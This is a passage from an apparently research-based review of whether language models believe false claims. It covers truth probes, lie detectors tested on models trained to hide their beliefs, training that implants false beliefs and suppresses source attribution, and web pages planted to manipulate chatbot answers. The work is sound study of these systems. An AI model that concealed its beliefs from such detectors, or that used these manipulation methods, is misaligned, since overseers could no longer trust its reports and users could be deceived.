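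Pr(act) is the probability that the model acts, for example by screening the patient or taking the bet. The threshold τ is the cut-off that the rule implies. The *logit* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50 per cent. α measures the model's general tendency to act or not, and β measures how strongly its choice depends on the gap between the credence and the threshold.

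Suppose that two models both have an α of 0, a z of 0.6 and a τ of 1/3, but β is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The credence of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which is three times the threshold's odds of 0.5. The first model's odds of acting are therefore 3 to 1, a chance of 75 per cent. The second's are 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, a chance of about 99 per cent. Although the models have the same credence and the same instruction, the first fails to act on them a quarter of the time.

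A single hidden number, z, predicted the most capable models' answers well. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the probability answers. When one of these models answered two cases differently, the predictions ranked the two cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number barely improved them.

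They also made harder predictions, for wordings or domains they had not used to fit the formula. This is a useful check because a formula can fit familiar questions well without capturing anything general about the model. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became much less so for weaker ones.

Weaker models' choices also depended on how a rule was worded. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow a threshold, although the two rules implied the same choice. Some people are also reluctant to bet, so this needn't mean that the models had no belief about the patient. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly found that larger models' answers to questions about their beliefs passed consistency checks more often.

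When Smolin and Wilder asked the best models for a probability, that one answer gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together. This partly addresses Keeling and Street's worry that nobody has explained why a model's credences should show up in what it writes, because the stated probability predicts what the model will choose, whether or not a credence produces both.

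### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning varies from one run to the next. To find out how much this affects the answer, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate chains of reasoning for each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each chain.

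Differences between the chains of thought a model wrote typically explained about half of the variation in its answers to a case. A model could therefore read the same patient profile twice and reach noticeably different views. But answers that followed one chain helped to predict answers that followed another, so the instances had much in common.

This supports treating the instance as the believer, at least for what a model works out from its context. It also makes a single conversation weak evidence of credulity, because where one instance of a chatbot accepts a false page, another might start by looking for the author's name and reject the page.

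### Why a skeptic can accept these results

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Someone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behavior, such as consciousness or the right kind of internal state, can treat z as a convenient summary of what the model does.

A hospital's risk calculator could pass much the same test. Suppose it computes a 60 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease, and makes a recommendation by comparing this with whatever threshold a doctor enters. That one number would predict its recommendation at every threshold, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

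The prompts also asked the models to write out their reasoning before each answer. A capable model could estimate the probability in writing and then do the arithmetic, so the consistency of its choices would partly reflect its skill at following instructions. The model could still believe the result, as a doctor can after working out a risk on paper, but the test is less informative about what the model would do without being asked to reason.

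The experiment wasn't designed to measure credulity, and the models had no particular reason to doubt the patient profiles. But researchers could adapt it by adding a false page to some cases, such as an invented study claiming that a common diet prevents kidney disease. If the page changed only the model's stated probability, the model might just be repeating the claim. The claim would be guiding the model's choices if all 16 answers changed in the way that a lower z would change them, though the model might still have accepted the claim only for the task.

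### How researchers train a truth probe

Looking inside a model might help distinguish belief from other causes of the same behavior. A model processes text in a series of stages called *layers*, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. A truth probe uses such a list to predict whether a sentence is true.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains how researchers usually train a probe to work as a lie detector. They label statements as true or false and feed each one to the model. They then copy the numbers from a late layer at or near the end of the statement, because numbers from an earlier token can't reflect the words after it. The probe receives only these numbers, not the statement, and turns them into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust the probe until it gives high values to true statements and low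 values to false ones, then test it on statements they left out of its training.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential early version of this test in 2023. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, including "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, since a probe that had only learned patterns in sentences about animals should fail on sentences about cities. The probes did fairly well on the subjects left out of their training.

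Labeling has a drawback, which is that the probe may learn what the researchers think is true. Collin Burns and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs no labels. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe how it uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is not closed". If p⁺ is the probe's value for the first statement and p⁻ its value for the second, training reduces the average over all pairs of

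(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite statements should. A probe could make it zero by giving every statement a value of 0.5, so the second term penalizes values near 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for values of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for values of 0.9 and 0.1.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method. They averaged the model's internal numbers over many true statements and subtracted the average over many false ones. The result is a *direction*, the set of changes that leads from the typical false statement to the typical true one. If each statement had only two internal numbers, and these averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first number would affect the probe. They also showed that shifting a false statement's internal numbers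 along this direction could make a model more likely to call the statement true.

### Whether probes detect truth

Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany truth. Their evidence was that rebuilt versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probes did poorly on negated sentences. One probe scored 82 per cent on ordinary scientific facts but only 37 per cent on negated ones. If it had ignored the word "not" completely, it would have scored about 18 per cent, so it seems to have responded to the negation, but much less than a reader who cared about truth would.

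Training the probe on more varied sentences might fix this failure. But Levinstein and Herrmann worry more generally that researchers can never include every kind of sentence, so the probe may always be using a shortcut that fails on sentences unlike those it was trained on.

The method of Burns and colleagues has the same problem, because being widely believed, like being true, is a property that a statement can have and its opposite can lack. A probe that detected this property would score well on simple facts, most of which people know, but would also mark popular myths as true. This would be a serious flaw in a study of credulity, because the model would appear to believe every common misconception. Schouten and colleagues note a related result by Farquhar and colleagues, who proved that an arbitrary probe can satisfy the method's requirements as well as any probe the method finds.

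In response, *Truth is Universal* (2024) defends the general approach. It describes earlier work with linear classifiers, simple probes that look for a direction, as compelling evidence that models represent truthfulness internally. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two categories. Adding categories seems sensible for a claim like Germain's hot-dog ranking. A model that has learned nothing about the contest needn't represent the ranking as either true or false, but a two-category probe would still have to place it somewhere between the two.

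*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is truthful. If so, a falsehood a model had learned from thousands of web pages might look much like a fact in its internal states. A probe could then show that the claim was familiar, but not whether the model believed it.

The most direct way to test a probe is to try it on a model that believes one thing and says another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) did this with 13 specially trained models. Their hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. The paper compared four lie detectors: two used the models' internal activity, one used token probabilities, and one was a judge that read the models' reasoning.

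In a separate test, prompts gave 31 ordinary models a reason to lie, and all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. But on the 13 trained models, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning became much less accurate. The judge, which did read it, still scored 82 per cent on a measure where guessing gets 50. It had an advantage, because Cooney had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

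These failures are stronger evidence against the probes than against the idea that models have beliefs, since a flawed probe can fail even if a model has beliefs. But because of them, a researcher can't settle whether a model believes a false page just by showing that a probe classifies the page's claim as true.

### How the readings change with context

Most early probes examined single statements, but a model reading a web page has a lot of other text in its context. Schouten and colleagues tested how earlier sentences affect a probe's output for a later one. For instance, a model that has just read that four children are playing in water should be more inclined to accept that the children are wet.

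The readings generally moved in the right direction. In one test on school science questions, a probe for Llama 2 7B gave conclusions an average value of 0.50 when they appeared alone. When relevant information came first, the average rose to 0.78 for conclusions that followed from it and fell to 0.24 for conclusions that conflicted with it.

When Schouten and colleagues replaced the relevant information with random characters, the same probe's readings changed by about as much on average as they had with the relevant information. Training a probe on examples that included relevant information roughly halved the effect of irrelevant text. So if a probe's reading of "the bridge is closed" rises after a model sees a page about the bridge, we can't assume that the page's claim caused the rise. A researcher would also need to test a page of similar length about something else.

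Schouten and colleagues also looked for a sign of credulity. Suppose a prompt says it is incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the model then has to judge in which month New York has the least daylight. A reader who believed the prompt would become less confident that the answer was December, while one who relied on her own knowledge would ignore the prompt.

Schouten and colleagues compared versions of the model OLMo 7B with and without *instruction tuning*, which teaches a model to follow requests. The instruction-tuned version was more sensitive in its later layers to whether the prompt called a statement correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. This fits Willison's view that models have to go along with what people supply to be useful.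 But the finding comes from one small model released in 2024, and companies' chatbot training has changed a great deal since.

In a further experiment, they altered Llama 2 13B's internal numbers for a piece of information, moving them in the direction of "false". The reading for a conclusion that depended on that information then fell by up to about ten percentage points. This partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a model must use a belief-like representation, since the model seems to draw on its assessment of one sentence when it processes another. However, the experiment measured the effect only on that reading, not on what the model would write.

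A conversation can reverse a probe's output. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic science, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the correct answer. The probe began to mark false answers as factual and true answers as not factual. It had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is usually the true one.

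Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary conversations and opposite day, so that it had to rely on a feature that stayed the same when the expected answers changed. They then placed longer conversations in the model's context. In one, an AI discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the format presented the AI's lines as Gemma's.

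The new probe's readings stayed roughly the same throughout for questions about basic science but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

| Questions | Before any conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, chakras conversation | 99% correct | 95% correct |
| Chakras | 78% correct | 0% correct |
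| Basic facts, consciousness conversation | 99% correct | 95% correct |
| The model's consciousness | 86% correct | 36% correct |

"Correct" is a debatable label for some questions about consciousness, which is why the chakras conversation is a useful comparison.

Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was playing a role than that the conversation changed what it believed about chakras. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched each time Gemma changed sides. People very rarely change their minds every time the other side speaks, so the switching is more like what an actor does when reading both parts.

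The readings changed much less after the model had apparently written a science fiction story, and one about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect. This suggests that a false claim has more influence when the model seems to have asserted it than when it appears in explicit fiction. A web page differs from both, because someone else makes the claim and presents it as true. Lampinen and colleagues did not test web pages, and they examined only a few conversations.

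The problem also affects other probes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 of their answers. They tested eight existing probes on these answers, and many failed to identify the falsehoods. The probes performed especially poorly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same persona.

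### Training a model to stop naming its source

Another clue to whether a reader believes a claim is whether she says where it came from. Someone who only accepts a page's claim for the moment will often say "according to this page", while someone who has absorbed it may state it without a source. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger use this clue in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They want a model that believes any claim placed under a certain label in its prompt, so that researchers can test how models behave in situations that are hard to stage.

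The main measure is the *belief rate*, the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the label or the prompt as its source. In one example, the label contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user wanted an itinerary for visiting Canada's capital. An itinerary with advice about altitude in New York would count towards the belief rate, unless the model had written "the provided facts say" anywhere in its answer or reasoning.

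The ordinary version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a belief rate of only 0.09 on simple questions. It sometimes went along with a false claim, but in the main tests it nearly always named the prompt as the source when it did. In a smaller comparison, it acted on the claim in 30 per cent of responses and left out the source in 8 per cent. These results look much more like acceptance of the claims than belief in them.

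Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on false documents, as in synthetic document fine-tuning, but put the label, followed by the document's claim, before each document. This in effect taught the model to be credulous towards one source, as its belief rate for claims it had never seen rose to 0.65 after training on 100 different claims and to 0.86 after 10,000.

The researchers looked for hidden doubts with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer related to falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". The table shows the average count just after the model had read the claim.

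| | False claim under the label | True claim under the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Model trained with labeled claims | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The ordinary model produced about one falsity word for every two layers when the claim was false, and almost none when it was true. After training, the difference nearly vanished. Models trained on a single false claim produced almost no falsity words for that claim (0.006) but still produced many for other false claims (0.324).

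This makes it less likely that the trained model was privately rejecting the claims while acting as if it accepted them. But training also reduced the count for false statements outside the label, from 1.74 to just over 0.3, so some of the change may reflect a general loss of the signs the lens detects. The generated documents also never mentioned the label, so the model may have learned to write without naming its source, whether or not it also learned to believe the claims.

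Sutradhar and Roger give a stronger warning about a later stage of training, in which they rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the label. The belief rate measures exactly this behavior, and it rose further, but they point out that the model might have learned only to keep quiet about its source. Similarly, if an interviewer paid people to stop saying "I read that", she would hear it less often whether or not anyone had changed their mind. The rise to 0.86 came before this stage, so the warning doesn't directly undermine it.

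In a separate check, a user told the model twice that a labeled claim was wrong. The ordinary model still held to the claim at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations. That rose to 47 per cent after training on the documents and 55 per cent after the reward stage.

However, learning to believe one false claim seems to have made these small models more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The ordinary model gave "real" an average probability of under 1 per cent. Models trained on a single false claim gave it 34 per cent, although the claim had nothing to do with the invented things. The model trained with labeled claims gave it 12 per cent.

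The results may not carry over to more capable models. When Sutradhar and Roger trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B, it acted on about 90 per cent of the claims, but at most 20 per cent of its responses did so without mentioning the prompt. Most of what looked like belief was the model following the label. Larger models may keep better track of where a claim came from, although this is a single comparison within one model family.

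The small models were also more likely to keep naming their source when a claim concerned events after their original training. They had no knowledge of those events that could make the claim seem familiar, so they tended to attribute it to the prompt. The claim that the footbridge closed in March is an example.

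## What deployed chatbots do with false web pages

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide what a model reads, but ChatGPT and Google Search choose the pages themselves. Users usually see only the question, the answer and perhaps some links, and the maker can change the product at any time. Tests of these products are therefore harder to interpret, but they involve the real web, including pages that people have planted for money.

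### The hot-dog champion

Germain's experiment in February 2026 began when Lily Ray, a specialist in *search engine optimization* (getting pages to appear high in search results), told him that companies could change chatbots' answers just by publishing posts on their own websites. He called his page "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he claimed on the page to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. The rest of the ranking included invented reporters and real ones who had let him use their names.

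Google's Gemini app and the AI Overview summaries above its search results repeated his text almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Only the first explanation would be a sign of vigilance, because a model can't reject a page that its search never found.

When Gizmodo repeated the question after Germain published his story, Google's summary answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it linked to Germain's page but dismissed it as misleading or humorous. Gizmodo concluded that the companies had noticed the hoax, but searches could by then find articles explaining it, which could have changed the answers even if nobody had changed the models.

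Germain had also invented traffic police who were famous for hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them while interviewing him for Scientific American, and Google presented them as real officers. His hot-dog story was already public by then, so whatever had corrected the hot-dog answer had not stopped Google from repeating his claim about the police.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with a page that ranked her first at a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named him champion. Germain thinks this was probably because several other pages, including his BBC article, repeated his claim, even though the article said it was false. If so, a correction can help a false claim by making it more prominent in search results, unless the model also accounts for the denial.

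### From question to answer

When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, a false claim can get through at any of several steps.

| Step | What happens | The hot-dog case |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The system decides whether to search and chooses the search terms | The question assumed that such champions existed |
| Ranking | A search engine orders the matching pages | Germain's page had almost no competition |
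| Selection | Software picks a few pages or extracts | It had little else to pick |
| Reading | The model processes the selected text in its context | The model did not act on signs of a joke or of self-promotion, if the extract included any |
| Summary | The model writes an answer, sometimes with links | A claim on one man's website became a plain statement of fact |

The language model could have limited the damage at the last step by answering that the only source was a post on Germain's own site, without judging whether the contest took place. The ranking step was much less useful here than it would have been on a familiar subject. In his interview with Scientific American, Germain contrasts obscure topics like this one with a question about Plato's main ideas, on which a great many sources agree.

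Suppose software picks five pages at random from 100 about Plato, one of which is false, and gives them to a model. The false page has a 5 per cent chance of being picked, and if it is, the other four pages contradict it, as does what the model learned about Plato in training. If only one page on the web covers a subject, that page will reach the model every time, and nothing in the context or the weights will contradict it. Real search engines don't pick at random, but a new page still has to outrank established ones on a popular subject. Gizmodo found that Google's data showed no measurable search interest in hot-dog-eating tech journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate.

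The lack of other coverage is itself evidence. Suppose that after reading Germain's page, someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the contest took place. She would expect to find another report of a real contest 75 per cent of the time, and of an invented one only 2 per cent of the time. If she searches and finds nothing, her credence should fall to

P(real | no other report) = (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 0.51.

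A lateral reader can make this adjustment, but a model that receives only extracts from matching pages may be unable to tell that a search for other reports found none.

Some chatbots do seem to count a lack of other sources as evidence against a claim. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand called Xarumei. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often didn't treat the brand as real because it was missing from their search results and training data. Applied to every brand, that rule would also reject real shops that have only just opened. ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, while Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, failed about 40 per cent of them. Perplexity confused Xarumei with Xiaomi and repeatedly described it as a smartphone maker, so a wrong answer doesn't always come from a false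 page. Ahrefs has a commercial interest in such results because it sells tools for search marketing.

Publishers can block the programs that collect web pages for chatbots. If reputable newspapers do this while the owners of planted sites allow collection, the pages still available to chatbots will be less reliable on average. But blocking doesn't always work. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that some retrieved information from publishers that had blocked them.

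### Google's rules against manipulation

Sites that break Google's spam policies can rank lower in its search results or disappear from them. According to PPC Land, Google clarified on May 15, 2026, that these policies also cover AI-generated answers in its search. Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example of spam. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the change introduced no new rules and that Google says it was already enforcing the existing ones this way.

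This policy affects how pages are ranked and doesn't make a model more skeptical of the pages that get through. It also has no direct effect on search systems run by other companies. Google has to recognize a page as manipulative before it can act, and a blog post in which the author ranks himself first looks much like many harmless ones. 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути* reports that researchers still planted other invented facts after the change, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate.

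An older part of the policy bans text that search engines can read but visitors can't see, such as white words on a white background. Software that extracts a page's text may pass these hidden words to the model, so a person who follows the link to check the answer would read a different text from the one the model was given. Google also bans *cloaking*, in which a site shows search engines one page and visitors another.

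### Fake shops in shopping advice

Stories about chatbots tend to feature their most absurd failures, such as Google's AI summaries suggesting glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Sensible answers from the same product rarely get reported. A test with a fixed set of questions avoids this bias because it counts the ordinary answers too.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested chatbots' shopping advice with Gauge, a firm that analyzes AI search. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands and collected 2,265 answers from each chatbot. The questions included which websites were best for buying a brand and whether the brand shipped internationally. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of Perplexity's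 answers contained at least one risky site, compared with 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's.

Of the 718 web addresses that Podqi classed as "risky", 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were inactive. Someone could later register an inactive address and open a fake shop there, but until then a shopper who follows the link only wastes a few seconds. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a chatbot would have led someone to a working scam. Podqi sells protection against fake shops, so it benefits if companies worry about them. The figures don't cover ordinary search results, so we can't tell from them whether a shopper would have been safer without a chatbot.

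Across the three products, 57 per cent of the answers with a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent warned about it. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24 per cent of its risky answers, and we estimate that Perplexity and Gemini together did so in about 3 per cent of theirs. About 610 answers contained a risky site, and about 55 of those carried a warning. ChatGPT produced about 180 of the risky answers and 43 of the warnings, which leaves roughly 12 warnings among 430 answers from the other two. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, but the gap between ChatGPT and the other two is large.

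A warning shows that some part of the system detected a problem after the search had returned the site. ChatGPT therefore seems to have judged risky sites better than Gemini did, though it showed them twice as often. Gemini's lower overall rate could come from a better search system or from a model that silently leaves out suspicious sites, and we can't tell which by counting the sites in its answers.

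Questions about regional websites and international shipping produced risky sites in 16 per cent of answers, the highest rate for any type of question. According to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, chatbots sometimes presented a regional store for a brand that had no official shop in that country. As in Germain's case, no genuine page existed that could have outranked the false one. Risky sites appeared about half as often for large brands as for less familiar ones, according to ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini*.

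A gap can also open when a genuine page disappears. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers copied Russell & Bromley's website after the company stopped operating as an independent retailer, and that the copies then appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Researchers suspect that the scammers set out to influence language models. But the copies might have appeared anyway, because they were among the closest remaining matches for the name.

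Google responded to the Podqi test by saying that Gemini provides links so that people can check its answers. But Germain told Scientific American that people click through from AI answers less than they did from ordinary search results, and that some of the linked pages don't contain the information.

A single answer is also weak evidence about a product. When the marketing agency Fractl asked the same question twice, about half the suggested brands changed (described in ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

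### Asking before and after a correction

In February 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact began another kind of test. Its reporters asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and xAI's Grok 4.

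Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months. An error rate can't be calculated from this figure without the total number of questions. One error can also include several wrong answers, such as when four models all mistook an AI-generated image of Earth for a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Full Fact recorded 33 of the errors before publication and six afterwards, and five of those six repeated an earlier mistake.

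Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned what a picture or video showed. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that couldn't open the file might have had to guess from the words around it. These errors still matter to anyone who uses a chatbot to check a viral picture, but most of them are weak evidence of how models judge the claims on a web page.

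One case did involve false pages. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The model accepted this similar story from its search results, perhaps because the question had prompted it to check only the one about Prince William.

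A correction could work quickly. In the second round of questions, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself once Full Fact's article was online. Two Gemini models still accepted the Artemis image, though another Gemini model and Grok used the article to reject it. A correction can fail because the search doesn't find it or because the model finds it but doesn't use it. With only one answer before the correction and one after, chance could also explain some of the changes.

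Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a channel for developers. Google said that when it put the same claims to Gemini's website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were presumably already online. The test can't show how the website would have answered on the day a false claim first spread.

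### Rejecting true news

In some of the errors that Full Fact found, chatbots rejected true information. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated the error after the fact check. Grok corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but claimed he was not the mayor.

A *training cut-off* is the date at which a model's training text ends. The weights reflect what people had written by then, so they can strongly encode a fact that is now out of date. The cut-off probably explains Grok's mistake, because Mamdani took office in January 2026, several months after xAI released Grok 4. It can't explain the mistake about the market fire, because the fire happened years before any of these models came out.

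*Fake (AI) News*, a post on the personal blog Status-Q, describes another example from a study by European broadcasters. Shortly after Pope Leo's election, the main AI assistants still named Francis when asked who the Pope was. This can happen at the query step, if the system treats the question as one the model can answer without a search. Microsoft's Copilot named Francis and mentioned in the same answer that he was dead. Newer information had apparently reached the model, but years of text about Pope Francis still determined the name it gave.

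Surprising true news and a planted hoax can look much alike to a model, because either may contradict what the model learned in training and at first appear on only a few pages. Telling the model the current date helps with the contradiction, since it signals that the world may have changed since training. To tell the news from the hoax, though, the system has to check who is reporting the claim and whether they have independent information.

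The model in the hot-dog case relied too much on a page in its context, while the models in the Pope case relied too much on their training, so a single scale of gullibility can't describe both errors. If a company made its chatbot rely more on search results, the chatbot would probably name the right Pope more often but also repeat more planted claims. Better judgment of sources could reduce both errors, but just making the model rely less on new pages would make the Pope error worse.

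An August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found signs of this trade-off. The ten leading chatbots it tested spread falsehoods 35 per cent of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the rate had doubled in a year, during which companies gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes also made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some questions. Declining questions had probably improved the earlier chatbots' scores, much as it did for the medical model MediPhi.

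Some of the claims in the audit had more elaborate support than Germain's page. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The report imitated a Romanian news outlet and included AI-generated audio in his voice. Six chatbots, including Claude, repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to sites in a Russian network that publishes false news. Several pages from one network can look like independent confirmation to a model or a person.

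Chatbots can also make errors when every page they read is honest. In the broadcasters' study, journalists from 22 public media organizations evaluated answers about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them and a major factual error in 20 per cent, according to DW. One assistant, asked about bird flu, said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article almost 20 years old. The article may have been accurate when it was published, so the assistant's mistake was to select an old page or overlook its date.

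A researcher could find out whether the search or the model caused an error by saving the pages that one chatbot's search returned and giving the same text to several models. If Claude rejected the hot-dog ranking with Germain's page in its context, that would be some evidence of discernment. If it repeated the ranking, its search probably just missed the page in February.

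## Tests given to both people and models

To find out whether a person would do better than a chatbot, a researcher has to give both the same page. Some studies have done this, though with simpler texts than Germain's article. Compared with people, the models trusted possible liars more, accepted far fewer popular myths and found a different kind of speaker credible.

### Telling lies from honest messages

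Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and models make nearly 1,000 judgments about whether a message was honest. People were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. They judged 59 to 64 per cent of the messages honest, while the models judged 67 to 99 per cent honest. Psychologists call the tendency to judge messages honest, whether or not they are, a *truth bias*.

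The models' range is wide because their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) gives the average results for the three models (GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and a version of GPT-4). The last column of the table shows the discernment these results imply.

| Wording of the question | Honest messages judged honest | Lies judged honest | Discernment |
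|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.8% | 99.0% | 0.8 points |
| Says the text might be deceptive | 98.8% | 95.5% | 3.3 points |
| Says half the texts are deceptive | 78.0% | 55.3% | 22.7 points |

If half the messages that people judged were honest, their accuracy corresponds to a discernment of at most about 6 points. So when told how common the lies were, the models were more trusting than people and better at telling lies from honest messages. When the question didn't mention honesty, GPT-4 did not suspect deception, which is how people behave according to truth-default theory.

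All three models are long out of date, and the original GPT-3.5 was no longer available when Barkett and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. They gave eight mostly newer models 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, and asked the same three kinds of question. The table shows the share of reviews that four of the models judged honest.

| Model | Neutral | Might be deceptive | Half are deceptive | Accuracy |
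|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 55–62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 53–61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 60–70% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 67–75% |

Models designed to reason before answering judged 59 per cent of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71 per cent for other models. The lower figure is within the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people, although Barkett and colleagues describe it as above human levels. Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce trust, since DeepSeek-R1 judged more reviews honest than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, with every wording.

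*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that instructions to reason step by step made smaller models more likely to call a text deceptive, while larger models stayed truth-biased. The paper suggests that models may judge whether a text is factually plausible instead of considering what its writer intended. That would work poorly on fake hotel reviews, because a claim that the room was clean is plausible whether or not the writer stayed there.

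Models can also be too suspicious. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. It judged 71.7 per cent of speakers honest when they described their feelings about friends, but judged more than three-quarters of people to be lying when interviewers questioned them about cheating.

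*Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, Michigan State University's account of one of the studies (Higley, 2025), reports that Gemini identified 85.8 per cent of the lies but only 19.5 per cent of the honest statements. Gemini therefore judged 19.5 per cent of the honest statements and 14.2 per cent of the lies to be honest, a discernment of only about 5 points. It caught so many lies mostly because it judged most statements, honest or not, to be lies.

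A judge like this does much worse when most people are honest. With the same two rates, Gemini would be right 53 per cent of the time if half the speakers were lying, but only 26 per cent of the time if a tenth were. Markowitz and Levine found a similar drop with another set of interviews, which people can judge with over 70 per cent accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent when a realistic share of the speakers were honest. The human figures came from earlier studies, so the people and the model did not take the test under identical conditions.

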